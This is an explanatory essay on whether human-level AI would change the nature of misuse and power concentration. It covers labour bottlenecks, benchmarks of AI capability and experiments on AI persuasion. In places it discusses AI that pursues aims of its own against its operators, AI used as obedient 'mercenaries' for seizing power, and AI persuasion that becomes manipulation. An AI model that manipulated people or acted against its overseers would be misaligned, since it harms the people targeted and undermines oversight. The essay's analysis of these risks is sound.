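# Would human-level AI across many domains change the nature of misuse and power concentration?

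## The claim, its premises, and what a change of nature would mean

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) and the concentration of power through AI are two central concerns of AI governance, the study of how companies, states and international bodies should steer the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, finds that criminals already use AI-generated content to deceive and defraud people. Human-level AI across many domains would perform as well as a skilled person on a wide range of tasks. It is an open question whether such AI would make manipulation, disinformation, attacks and seizures of power different in kind, or only more common and cheaper to carry out.

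People who expect human-level AI to change the nature of misuse and power concentration point to the labour that both require. A propaganda office needs writers, a biological weapons programme needs microbiologists, and a coup needs officers who pass on the orders. Such people are scarce and expensive, and some of them refuse, leak or quit. If software can do their work, a long-standing limit on large-scale harm disappears. Sceptics reply that a lack of skill seldom held these projects back, that defenders get the same software, and that institutions adopt new tools slowly.

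Specialists take both harms seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025, a method in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power, assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards to present practice. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to goods such as democratic norms. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%. These averages reveal little about how the harm would happen, because an expert who expects a flood of ordinary cyberattacks could give the same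 number as one who expects a new sort of attack.

### The five premises

Writers on the subject seldom set the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises.

1. AI reaches human-level competence in enough domains.
2. Copying that competence costs little.
3. Skilled and willing labour was the limiting input in manipulation, attacks and the seizure of power.
4. Defenders and institutions do not adapt in time.
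5. The distribution of access to AI favours abuse.

A limiting input is anything whose scarcity holds a project back. It may be skill or labour, but it could equally be attention, materials or loyal helpers.

The competence premise depends on what counts as "enough". If AI can carry out nine of a plot's ten steps, the plotters still have to find someone for the tenth. Proponents also differ over how good the AI has to be. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), one of the fullest recent statements of the worry, sets the bar well above a skilled person. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Conclusions about AI that capable may not hold for AI that only matches a competent professional.

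Cheap copying is what separates human-level AI from one more expert. A microbiologist takes decades to raise and train and then works one shift a day. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world may respond more slowly. The idea is older than the current models. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called an AI system "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Their example was face recognition, which an owner can run on any number of camera feeds for much less than the wages of human watchers. (Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the 26 authors.)

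Most of the dispute is about the labour premise, which contains two claims. The first is about skill. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that in all misuse, AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts and considerable resources. Amodei applies this to biology, the area that worries him most, in an essay passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He suggests that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI, but also mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, lack of skill cannot be the only reason mass killings with biological weapons are so rare.

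The other claim is about willingness. In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. If they simply follow instructions, he writes, this is "a country of mercenaries". Such mercenaries could replace both the experts a plotter could not find and the experts who would have refused to help. A lone attacker mostly lacks skill, while a would-be dictator can hire skilled people but has more trouble getting them to obey. Evidence that AI supplies either skill or obedience is therefore not evidence that it matters for the other.

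Brundage and colleagues also argue that automation may make attackers more willing to do things they would otherwise avoid, because distance from their victims makes them feel less and fear discovery less. They cite military drone operators, who often develop post-traumatic stress even though they kill from far away, as a sign that even limited contact with victims affects people. The inference is plausible, but evidence about soldiers may not apply to criminals.

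In their 2018 forecast, Brundage and colleagues described what would happen if adequate defences did not develop. They left open where the balance between attackers and defenders would settle in the long run. A program that searches software for flaws can help people repair them as well as exploit them. The premise about defence is thus a claim about timing, and it can be true of a hospital with old computers and false of a large bank in the same year.

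The access premise means different things for different harms. Lone attackers become dangerous only if capable AI is widely available, for instance as an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. A government or company gains a decisive advantage only if few actors have the best AI. Both conditions can hold at once if a few organisations keep the strongest systems while somewhat weaker ones spread widely. But measures against one danger can worsen the other. Martin makes a similar point about surveillance in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. A state may need surveillance against terrorists with dangerous AI, and may then keep extending it for its own ends.

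The premises about competence and copying concern the technology itself, so they hold or fail more or less together for manipulation, attacks and coups, though each requires different skills. The premises about labour, defence and access have to be judged separately for each harm. So the conclusion may well be right about one harm and wrong about another, and a general yes or no would hide that. Martin scores the dangers separately, rating war as highly severe and moderately plausible, a stable worldwide totalitarian order as fairly severe but not very plausible, and a slow decay of social resilience as very plausible but less severe. Martin says these scores rest on initial intuition, so they are weak forecasts, but scoring each danger separately is still the right procedure.

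### Misuse, power concentration and AI with its own aims

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share or check. The two overlap when, for example, a general uses AI to stage a coup. But power can also concentrate without any plan to do harm, as when a company comes to decide what most people read through ordinary commerce.

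Classifications of AI risk differ on whether power concentration is a form of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which arise from widespread deployment. Grey and Segerie use a similar division and place power concentration under systemic risks, which in their account no single actor intends. Amodei's list in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes "misuse for seizing power". Both classifications can be useful, because power can become concentrated with or without anyone intending it. The labour premise bears mainly on the intentional kind, since helpers who might refuse are an obstacle to someone trying to seize power. A gradual shift of customers to one supplier doesn't depend on such helpers.

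The definition also excludes wealth, except where it buys control over decisions. Saeri and colleagues define their category more broadly, as the concentration of power and resources and the unfair distribution of benefits, so their 18% covers a good deal of economic inequality as well as political control.

Misuse is distinguished by human intention from misalignment, in which an AI acts on aims of its own. Martin counts as misuse the catastrophes that result from human decisions and sets aside those in which an AI system works against its operators. Saeri and colleagues distinguish "weapons and cyberattacks", where a person has to use the AI, from "dangerous capabilities", where the harm could come through misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two categories overlap in practice, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. By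 contrast, Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, groups under "rogue AIs" all powerful systems that execute harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome.

Bengio's grouping blurs the labour premise, though for many purposes this does no harm, since the victims are no better off either way. The premise assumes that AI does what its users want, even when they want to do harm, and so does the claim about misuse and power. That assumption fails for a system with its own aims, and a dictator who relies on one has acquired an unpredictable subordinate. It also fails for a model whose developer has successfully trained it to refuse harmful requests. Amodei states the assumption of obedience in *The Adolescence of Technology* before he turns to misuse.

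### Three tests for a change of nature

Without a criterion, whether a harm is "different in kind" can easily become a matter of taste. A harm changes its nature if an input that limited it disappears, new kinds of actor become capable of it, or an existing check on it stops working. Any other change only increases the amount of harm or lowers the cost of causing it.

A limiting input disappears when AI supplies so much of it that something else becomes the obstacle. The test of new actors is met when a new kind of actor becomes able to cause a harm, as when one person can do what only states could do before. Fifty more criminal gangs taking up a fraud that gangs already practise would increase the number of victims but would not meet the test. A check is anything that stops or exposes a project, such as a soldier who refuses to fire, a clerk who knows the customer's voice, or the chance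 that investigators trace an attack to its source.

More harm of the same kind can still be a disaster, but a change in kind needs a different remedy. A society can respond to a greater volume of harm by expanding its existing checks, for example by hiring more investigators and improving filters. Expanding a check that has stopped working does nothing, so somebody has to invent a replacement.

Brundage and colleagues proposed the best-known earlier scheme. They started from a 2017 workshop at Oxford and looked only about five years ahead, so the period they covered has now passed. They predicted that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and the typical character of threats would change. Their scheme sorts attacks by how they look, while the three tests sort them by what used to prevent them, and the resulting categories don't match exactly.

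Brundage and colleagues used "expansion" to mean that cheaper attacks would bring in more actors, a higher rate of attack and more targets. A higher rate is only a change of degree, and more actors may be too, unless they are of a new kind. But their main example, spear phishing, goes further than the word "expansion" suggests. Spear phishing is fraud by messages tailored to one victim. Somebody has to choose the target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible, all of which takes skilled labour. Ordinary phishing skips this work and relies on volume to make up for a very low success rate. Attackers therefore have to trade scale against effectiveness. If AI does the research and the writing, that trade-off weakens, and the attacker may not even need to speak the victim's language. Each message would still look like thousands before it, but skilled human labour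 would no longer be a limiting input, which makes this a change of nature on the three tests.

The mismatch is reversed for new threats. Brundage and colleagues meant attacks that are impractical for people, such as imitating a particular person's voice or choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm. A new technique does not by itself create a new kind of harm. Voice imitation matters only because people have relied on a familiar voice to confirm who is calling, and where they no longer can, a check has failed.

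No number of human pilots could steer a drone swarm, so the obstacle is not a shortage of labour. AI may also change the nature of some harms by doing what people cannot do at all, and the five premises do not cover this because they concern only human-level competence.

The third change on the 2018 list, altered character, meant attacks that are more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Effectiveness and targeting are matters of degree, but harder attribution weakens a check, because people who expect to face the consequences have a reason to hold back. The list does not bring out another check, the need for other people's cooperation. Saeri and colleagues report a more recent argument that today's distribution of power depends on the need of economies and states for human labour, thought and consent. If that need fades,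 a check on power concentration fails, which meets the test for a change of nature even without any new weapon.

### A worked example: the price of a conversation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign wants to change people's minds in private ten-minute conversations. One person paid $100 a day can hold 40 of them, or $2.50 each. A million conversations would then take 25,000 working days, or about a hundred people for a year, and cost $2.5 million. If AI can hold the same conversation for 5 cents, a million would cost $50,000.

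Whether this changes anything fundamental depends on a number that has nothing to do with AI, namely how many people are prepared to talk. The campaign can reach no more people than its budget allows and no more than will engage:

people reached = the smaller of (budget ÷ cost per conversation) and (people willing to engage)

| | 1,000,000 people will engage | 20,000 people will engage |
|---|---|---|
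| Cost of reaching them all with human staff | $2,500,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of reaching them all with AI | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| People reached for $50,000 with human staff | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| People reached for $50,000 with AI | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The cost falls to a fiftieth in both columns, so even a steep fall in cost does not prove a change in nature. If a million people will engage with the campaign, labour was the limiting input, and AI removes that limit. Someone with $50,000 can now do what used to take $2.5 million and a staff of a hundred, so a new kind of actor may now be able to run such a campaign. It also no longer needs the hundred employees, any of whom might have gone to a newspaper. If only 20,000 people will engage, attention was already the limiting input, and two people could have done the work in a year without AI. In that case AI saves the campaign $49,000 but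 does not help it reach anyone new.

The example assumes that AI persuades as well as a person does, which experiments would have to test. It also covers only one campaign. If rival campaigns have the same savings and target the same 20,000 people, attention becomes even scarcer, and each campaign may reach fewer people than before.

### Who argues what

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind disputes about the risks and effects of AI. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then independently broke each summary into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it, and a third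 model compared the results and produced a final version. The method sorts premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations, and it fills in premises that the speaker left unsaid.

The extraction produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 combinations of guest and episode. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. However, the guests of one podcast are a sample of prominent speakers, not of expert opinion.

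These guests are mostly pessimistic about misuse and power. Koçak and colleagues counted 138 conclusions on the concentration of corporate and state power, of which 101 were pessimistic and 25 optimistic. Of 114 conclusions on misinformation and manipulation, 89 were pessimistic and 11 optimistic. Opinion on human extinction was far more evenly divided, with 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. A conclusion counts as pessimistic here if the speaker sees a danger, whether a new kind or more of an existing one.

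Koçak and colleagues catalogued in detail the chains of reasoning used in the debate on extinction. Eight speakers argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, and that the harm they do comes from human decisions that they enable or amplify, such as manipulation, surveillance and weapons. They conclude that the danger to civilisation lies in human misuse and not in autonomous machines. This chain is on the optimistic side of the catalogue because the speakers bring up misuse to play down the threat from AI itself. Sergey Levine, for instance, said that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, and rejected the idea that the systems are too capable.

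Seven speakers on the pessimistic side argue that a few organisations or states will end up with powerful AI and use it for surveillance and subjugation, resulting in control over whole populations that may prove permanent. Three others argue that AI makes destructive abilities cheaper and easier to obtain for malevolent individuals who want to do as much harm as possible. The first argument depends on narrow access to AI and the second on wide access, which is the same ambiguity in the access premise as before. Neither argument, as condensed in the catalogue, includes a reason why defenders would fail to keep up or evidence that a shortage of capable people was previously the obstacle. Such gaps are common in the corpus. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of all conclusions.

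Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gives the fullest reply they print. He disputes the labour premise, arguing that a language model adds nothing meaningful to search engines and libraries for someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon, and that building such a weapon takes practical expertise no language model can provide. He adds that even states refrain from using biological weapons, because they could not protect their own populations and because of international bans. He also disputes the premise about defence. He expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and he points out that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs. On access, he argues that advances spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

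Some of these replies may hold up longer than others. How much a language model adds to a library depends on the model, and LeCun was speaking in 2024. The need for practical laboratory skill is likely to last longer. The protective assistant is a forecast, and it would help only the people who have one. The appeal to past countermeasures faces an objection from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose chain Koçak and colleagues set beside LeCun's. He argues that some failures leave no chance to learn from them and try again. He has uncontrollable AI in mind, but the objection applies equally to an engineered pandemic or a dictatorship that nobody can remove, and hardly at all to fraud. LeCun also argues that advances spread too quickly for one party to dominate for long, but the same spread would put dangerous abilities within reach of the malevolent individuals whom the three pessimists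 fear.

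## What human-level competence across many domains means, and where AI stands

People differ in what they can do, so "human-level" AI could mean AI that matches a school-leaver, a working professional or the best person alive. Definitions also differ in how many kinds of task one system must do at the chosen level. Most use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Which humans, and which tasks

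In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which researchers still build on or dispute when they define AGI. They rated performance and generality separately. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across most tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The word "skilled" matters because, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly chosen people. An AI that matched the median specialist could therefore stand in for the people a plotter would otherwise have to recruit, as the labour premise requires.

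Morris and colleagues allowed only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their version suits the study of misuse better, because a system that can do half the work involved in a fraud is neither narrow nor general.

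*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and the tests are adapted from ones psychologists give to people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed no score for a later model, so the 57% is a poor guide to the systems of December 2026.

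*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. It proposes combining many kinds of average, from lenient to strict. The ordinary average is lenient, because a zero in one ability takes only ten points off GPT-5's total. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is much stricter, because a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores about 24% over the whole range. If a harmful project really needs all ten abilities, the strict averages better reflect how capable AI is of carrying it out.

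Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Burnell and colleagues also name ten faculties, but they propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, a lower bar than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults. They found large gaps in the available tests, including tests of social cognition, the ability to interpret other people and respond appropriately. Manipulation depends on this ability, so the gaps make its danger harder to judge.

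Amodei's "powerful AI", in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a far more demanding idea. It has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, from video to a mouse and keyboard, and does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
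- It has no body, but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Millions of copies can run at once, each much faster than a person.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate, with some of them specialised.

| Definition | Whom the AI must match | Breadth | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | Median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | Physical work |
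| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Physical skill and specialist know-how |
| Burnell and colleagues, middle profile | Median adult with secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | What the system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, and any work done through a computer | A body of its own |

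### What survives at the weaker level

Many arguments about "human-level AI" depend on AI closer to the level Amodei describes. A simple test is whether a competent professional could do the work today. If so, equally competent AI removes the shortage of such people. Work that nobody can do today requires AI that is better than everybody.

Much of the argument still holds at the weaker level of ability. People of ordinary skill can read intercepted letters, talk pensioners out of their savings and write propaganda. If the labour premise is right that the need for human workers limits these activities, AI that is merely competent, cheap and obedient is enough to remove that limit, and Amodei's "mercenaries" don't have to be geniuses.

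Other conclusions don't hold if AI is only human-level. A lasting military lead based on inventions that no rival can match requires AI that outdoes the rival's best scientists, as does a weapon that no living specialist knows how to make. A million copies of a median chemist could do a great deal of chemistry, but it's doubtful that they could do what one exceptional chemist can.

Projects that a few specialists could already carry out fall between these, and many of the worries about biological weapons concern projects of this kind. The well-educated-adult standard is misleading here, because Hendrycks and colleagues' test leaves out specialised economic know-how. An AI that scored 100% on it would have a good general education but no microbiologist's training. The systems of 2025 had roughly the opposite profile, with plenty of knowledge but no lasting memory. A user can partly make up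 for the missing memory by having the system keep notes, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their tools, rather than the model alone.

### Why breadth can matter more than any one skill

Suppose a project has ten stages that each take people ten days, for a total of 100 days. If AI makes nine of the stages 100 times faster, those nine take 0.9 days in total, but the tenth still takes ten. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster than before. If AI also speeds up the tenth stage by the same factor, the project takes one day and is 100 times faster.

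Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. In the example, p is 0.9 and s is 100. Raising s to 1,000 by improving the nine skills AI already has increases the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Adding the missing skill instead, with s still at 100, increases it to 100. For this purpose, a system that is superb at nine skills may be much less useful than one that is fairly good at all ten.

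Plotters want secrecy as well as speed, and partial automation affects the two differently. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a plot has ten stages, that each stage needs one helper who knows about the plot, and that each helper independently has a one-in-five chance of going to the police. With ten helpers, the plot stays secret about 11% of the time. If AI handles nine of the stages, the plot needs only one helper and stays secret 80% of the time. Automating nine stages brings most of the possible gain in secrecy, so a conspiracy could benefit a good deal from AI long before AI can do everything.

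The example also treats the ten stages as if any of them might be the last automated. In practice, AI will probably take over computer work first, and the remaining stages will tend to be physical, social or legal, such as growing the culture, winning over the garrison commander or obtaining a signature that a bank will accept. If these stages are the slowest to automate, the speed-up could stay near 9 for years, however capable the models become. Amodei concedes part of this in his caveat about the slowness of the physical world.

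His definition also contains a partial answer, since powerful AI can order materials and give directions to people. A hired courier might complete the last stage without knowing its purpose. The courier would be no faster than before, but the plotter would have one fewer accomplice who could reveal the plan.

### Which harms need how much capability

If different harms require different levels of AI, no single threshold marks when AI becomes dangerous. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, March 2025) sorts harms by the level of AI they require. Carlini, a security researcher, published the essay just after leaving Google and shortly before joining Anthropic.

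Of the harms Carlini ranked, large-scale phishing requires the least capable models, not much better than those available at the time. A model might research a tailored message in minutes or hours, at a tiny fraction of what a person's time costs, and Carlini noted that models had become about 100 times cheaper in three years. Mass surveillance would require slightly better models. He argued that governments and companies already collect the data and lack only affordable ways to process it. Mass unemployment would require models "quite a bit better" than those of 2025. He placed catastrophic acts by individuals, such as making a biological weapon, last, in a world where AI outperforms people at basically every task and has more knowledge and skill than any one person.

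That last placement is debatable. Some catastrophic attacks need only the skill of existing specialists, so they fall within what a competent professional could do, and AI might supply that skill in one field while remaining mediocre in others. Carlini's ordering is more persuasive for the lower levels, partly because AI can cause those harms even if it makes mistakes. A phisher loses almost nothing when a message fails. He also doubts that people in power would mind if a surveillance system wrongly flagged one person in a few thousand.

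Errors are much more likely to ruin a long plan. If an AI gets each of ten steps right half the time and nobody can repeat a step, the plan works about once in 1,024 attempts. Repeating steps helps greatly when failures do little harm and are quickly visible, as with a computer program, but much less in a mutiny. So the reliability of AI matters a lot for the harms at the top of Carlini's list but rather little for those at the bottom.

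### What the best systems do in December 2026

AI has gone furthest past the human standard in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of math problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. That month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems, so AI already meets one of Amodei's examples of Nobel-level ability, proving unsolved theorems.

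The same model is much less impressive at ordinary computer work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar puzzles, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday software and on which its predecessor scored 65.7%. No single model leads in every domain, either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering.

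Test scores of this kind reveal little about how long a task an AI can complete. The non-profit METR tries to measure this with a "time horizon", described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

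GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were long enough to separate the best models. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

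A horizon of a week doesn't mean that AI can do any week's work. METR compares the agents with people who start a task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure gives a true scale of how much more capable AI has become. If Lewis is right, claims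 that AI is "improving exponentially" and claims that it has "hit a wall" are both hard to support. Both criticisms are consistent with the fact that agents now complete jobs they could not complete a year ago.

### Judgement, reliability and physical work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports tests on work that has no answer key. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and success is hard to reward when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. The gap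 is narrowing, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

AI models show the same weakness on real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that top Epoch's capabilities index.

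In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. By November, according to company figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. These tasks all come from one industry, and even there success rates ranged from 25% to 79%.

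Physical work is harder to assess, because almost none of this evidence concerns it. METR's tasks, FrontierMath and OSWorld are all done on a computer, and the definitions from Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Amodei don't require physical skill. An AI could meet any of these definitions without being able to handle a pipette, and good results on these tests are no evidence that it can.

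### Forecasts and a dissent

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

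Other data point to acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures from OpenAI on how well its models predict text before any further training. Since February 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 until then. However, the text came from OpenAI's own code, and no one knows how much competence a given improvement in prediction brings.

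Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, AI had reached about 40 hours, or a working week, though on a revised set of tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these forecasts rest on the wrong evidence. Naam compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform in the companies' own work, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

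These horizons of minutes are more consistent with OpenAI's other results than they seem. An agent that completes about half of all jobs lasting a few hours may well succeed four times out of five only on jobs lasting minutes. Naam's ratios may still be too large. He had to convert the newest models' METR-style horizon from another index, and some of the tasks that employees give agents may be impossible for anyone. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. Even so, his evidence comes from actual work, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything within a year or so. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that today's AI can do harm, because a fraudster can tolerate more failures than a research manager can.

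### How far the competence premise already holds

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and much of the disagreement is about where to set the standard. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in early 2026 that it could arrive in five years. The 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* placed AI at the "emerging" stage, one below "competent".

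How far the premise of human-level competence holds depends on the domain. In mathematics, AI has surpassed skilled professionals and, on many problems, the best specialists. In programming and other technical work with a checkable result, it matches skilled people on many tasks that take them up to about a week, though it fails often enough that someone has to check its work. The premise holds there for any project that allows repeated attempts. It holds only partly for general office work, where the best models fall short of a good employee, and for decisions about what is worth doing, where they are improving from a low level. Nobody has shown that it holds for physical work.

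Carlini's two lowest levels, phishing and surveillance, required models only slightly better than those of early 2025, and current models are well beyond that. AI has not yet reached his highest level, which is outperforming people at basically everything. Social skill is the hardest ability to assess, because standard tests barely cover it and a model's mathematics score doesn't predict whether it can change a stranger's mind.

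## Persuasion and manipulation: what the experiments show

Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness by having models argue with tens of thousands of strangers and recording their beliefs before and afterwards. In the largest experiment comparing AI with people, AI was more persuasive in written conversation than every group it was matched against, including champion debaters. There is now little doubt that AI is good at persuading people who have agreed to talk. It is much less clear how often such conversations would happen outside a paid experiment, or whether people would act on them if it meant a real sacrifice.

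### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is any communication that changes what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a known bias. On this view, manipulation wrongs the target even when it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert their reasoning.

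An accurate argument can still be manipulative. Suppose a campaign learns that burglars once broke into a man's house, and sends him correct burglary statistics to win his support for longer prison sentences. The campaign chose these figures in the hope that he would be too frightened to ask whether longer sentences reduce burglary. This is manipulation because it relies on his fear instead of on evidence that longer sentences work. Fact-checking would not detect it, since every figure is correct and a locksmith might send him the same ones as good advice.

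Suppose a volunteer gives the man a false burglary figure that she sincerely believes. She misleads him, and he may be just as badly off, but she doesn't manipulate him because she isn't trying to bypass his judgement. AI cases are harder to classify because a language model that invents a statistic has no obvious good or bad faith, so the intentions that matter are those of the people who deployed it. If they told it to be as persuasive as possible, knowing that this makes it less accurate, they are closer to the liar than to the volunteer.

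Most experiments don't separate persuasion from manipulation. They measure whether people changed their minds, regardless of whether the methods were honest.

### How researchers measure an effect

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI model that tries to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something harmless. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. If the control group ends at 50 and the other group at 60, the effect is ten points. Everyone may have shifted a little while most stayed on the side where they started, so a ten-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

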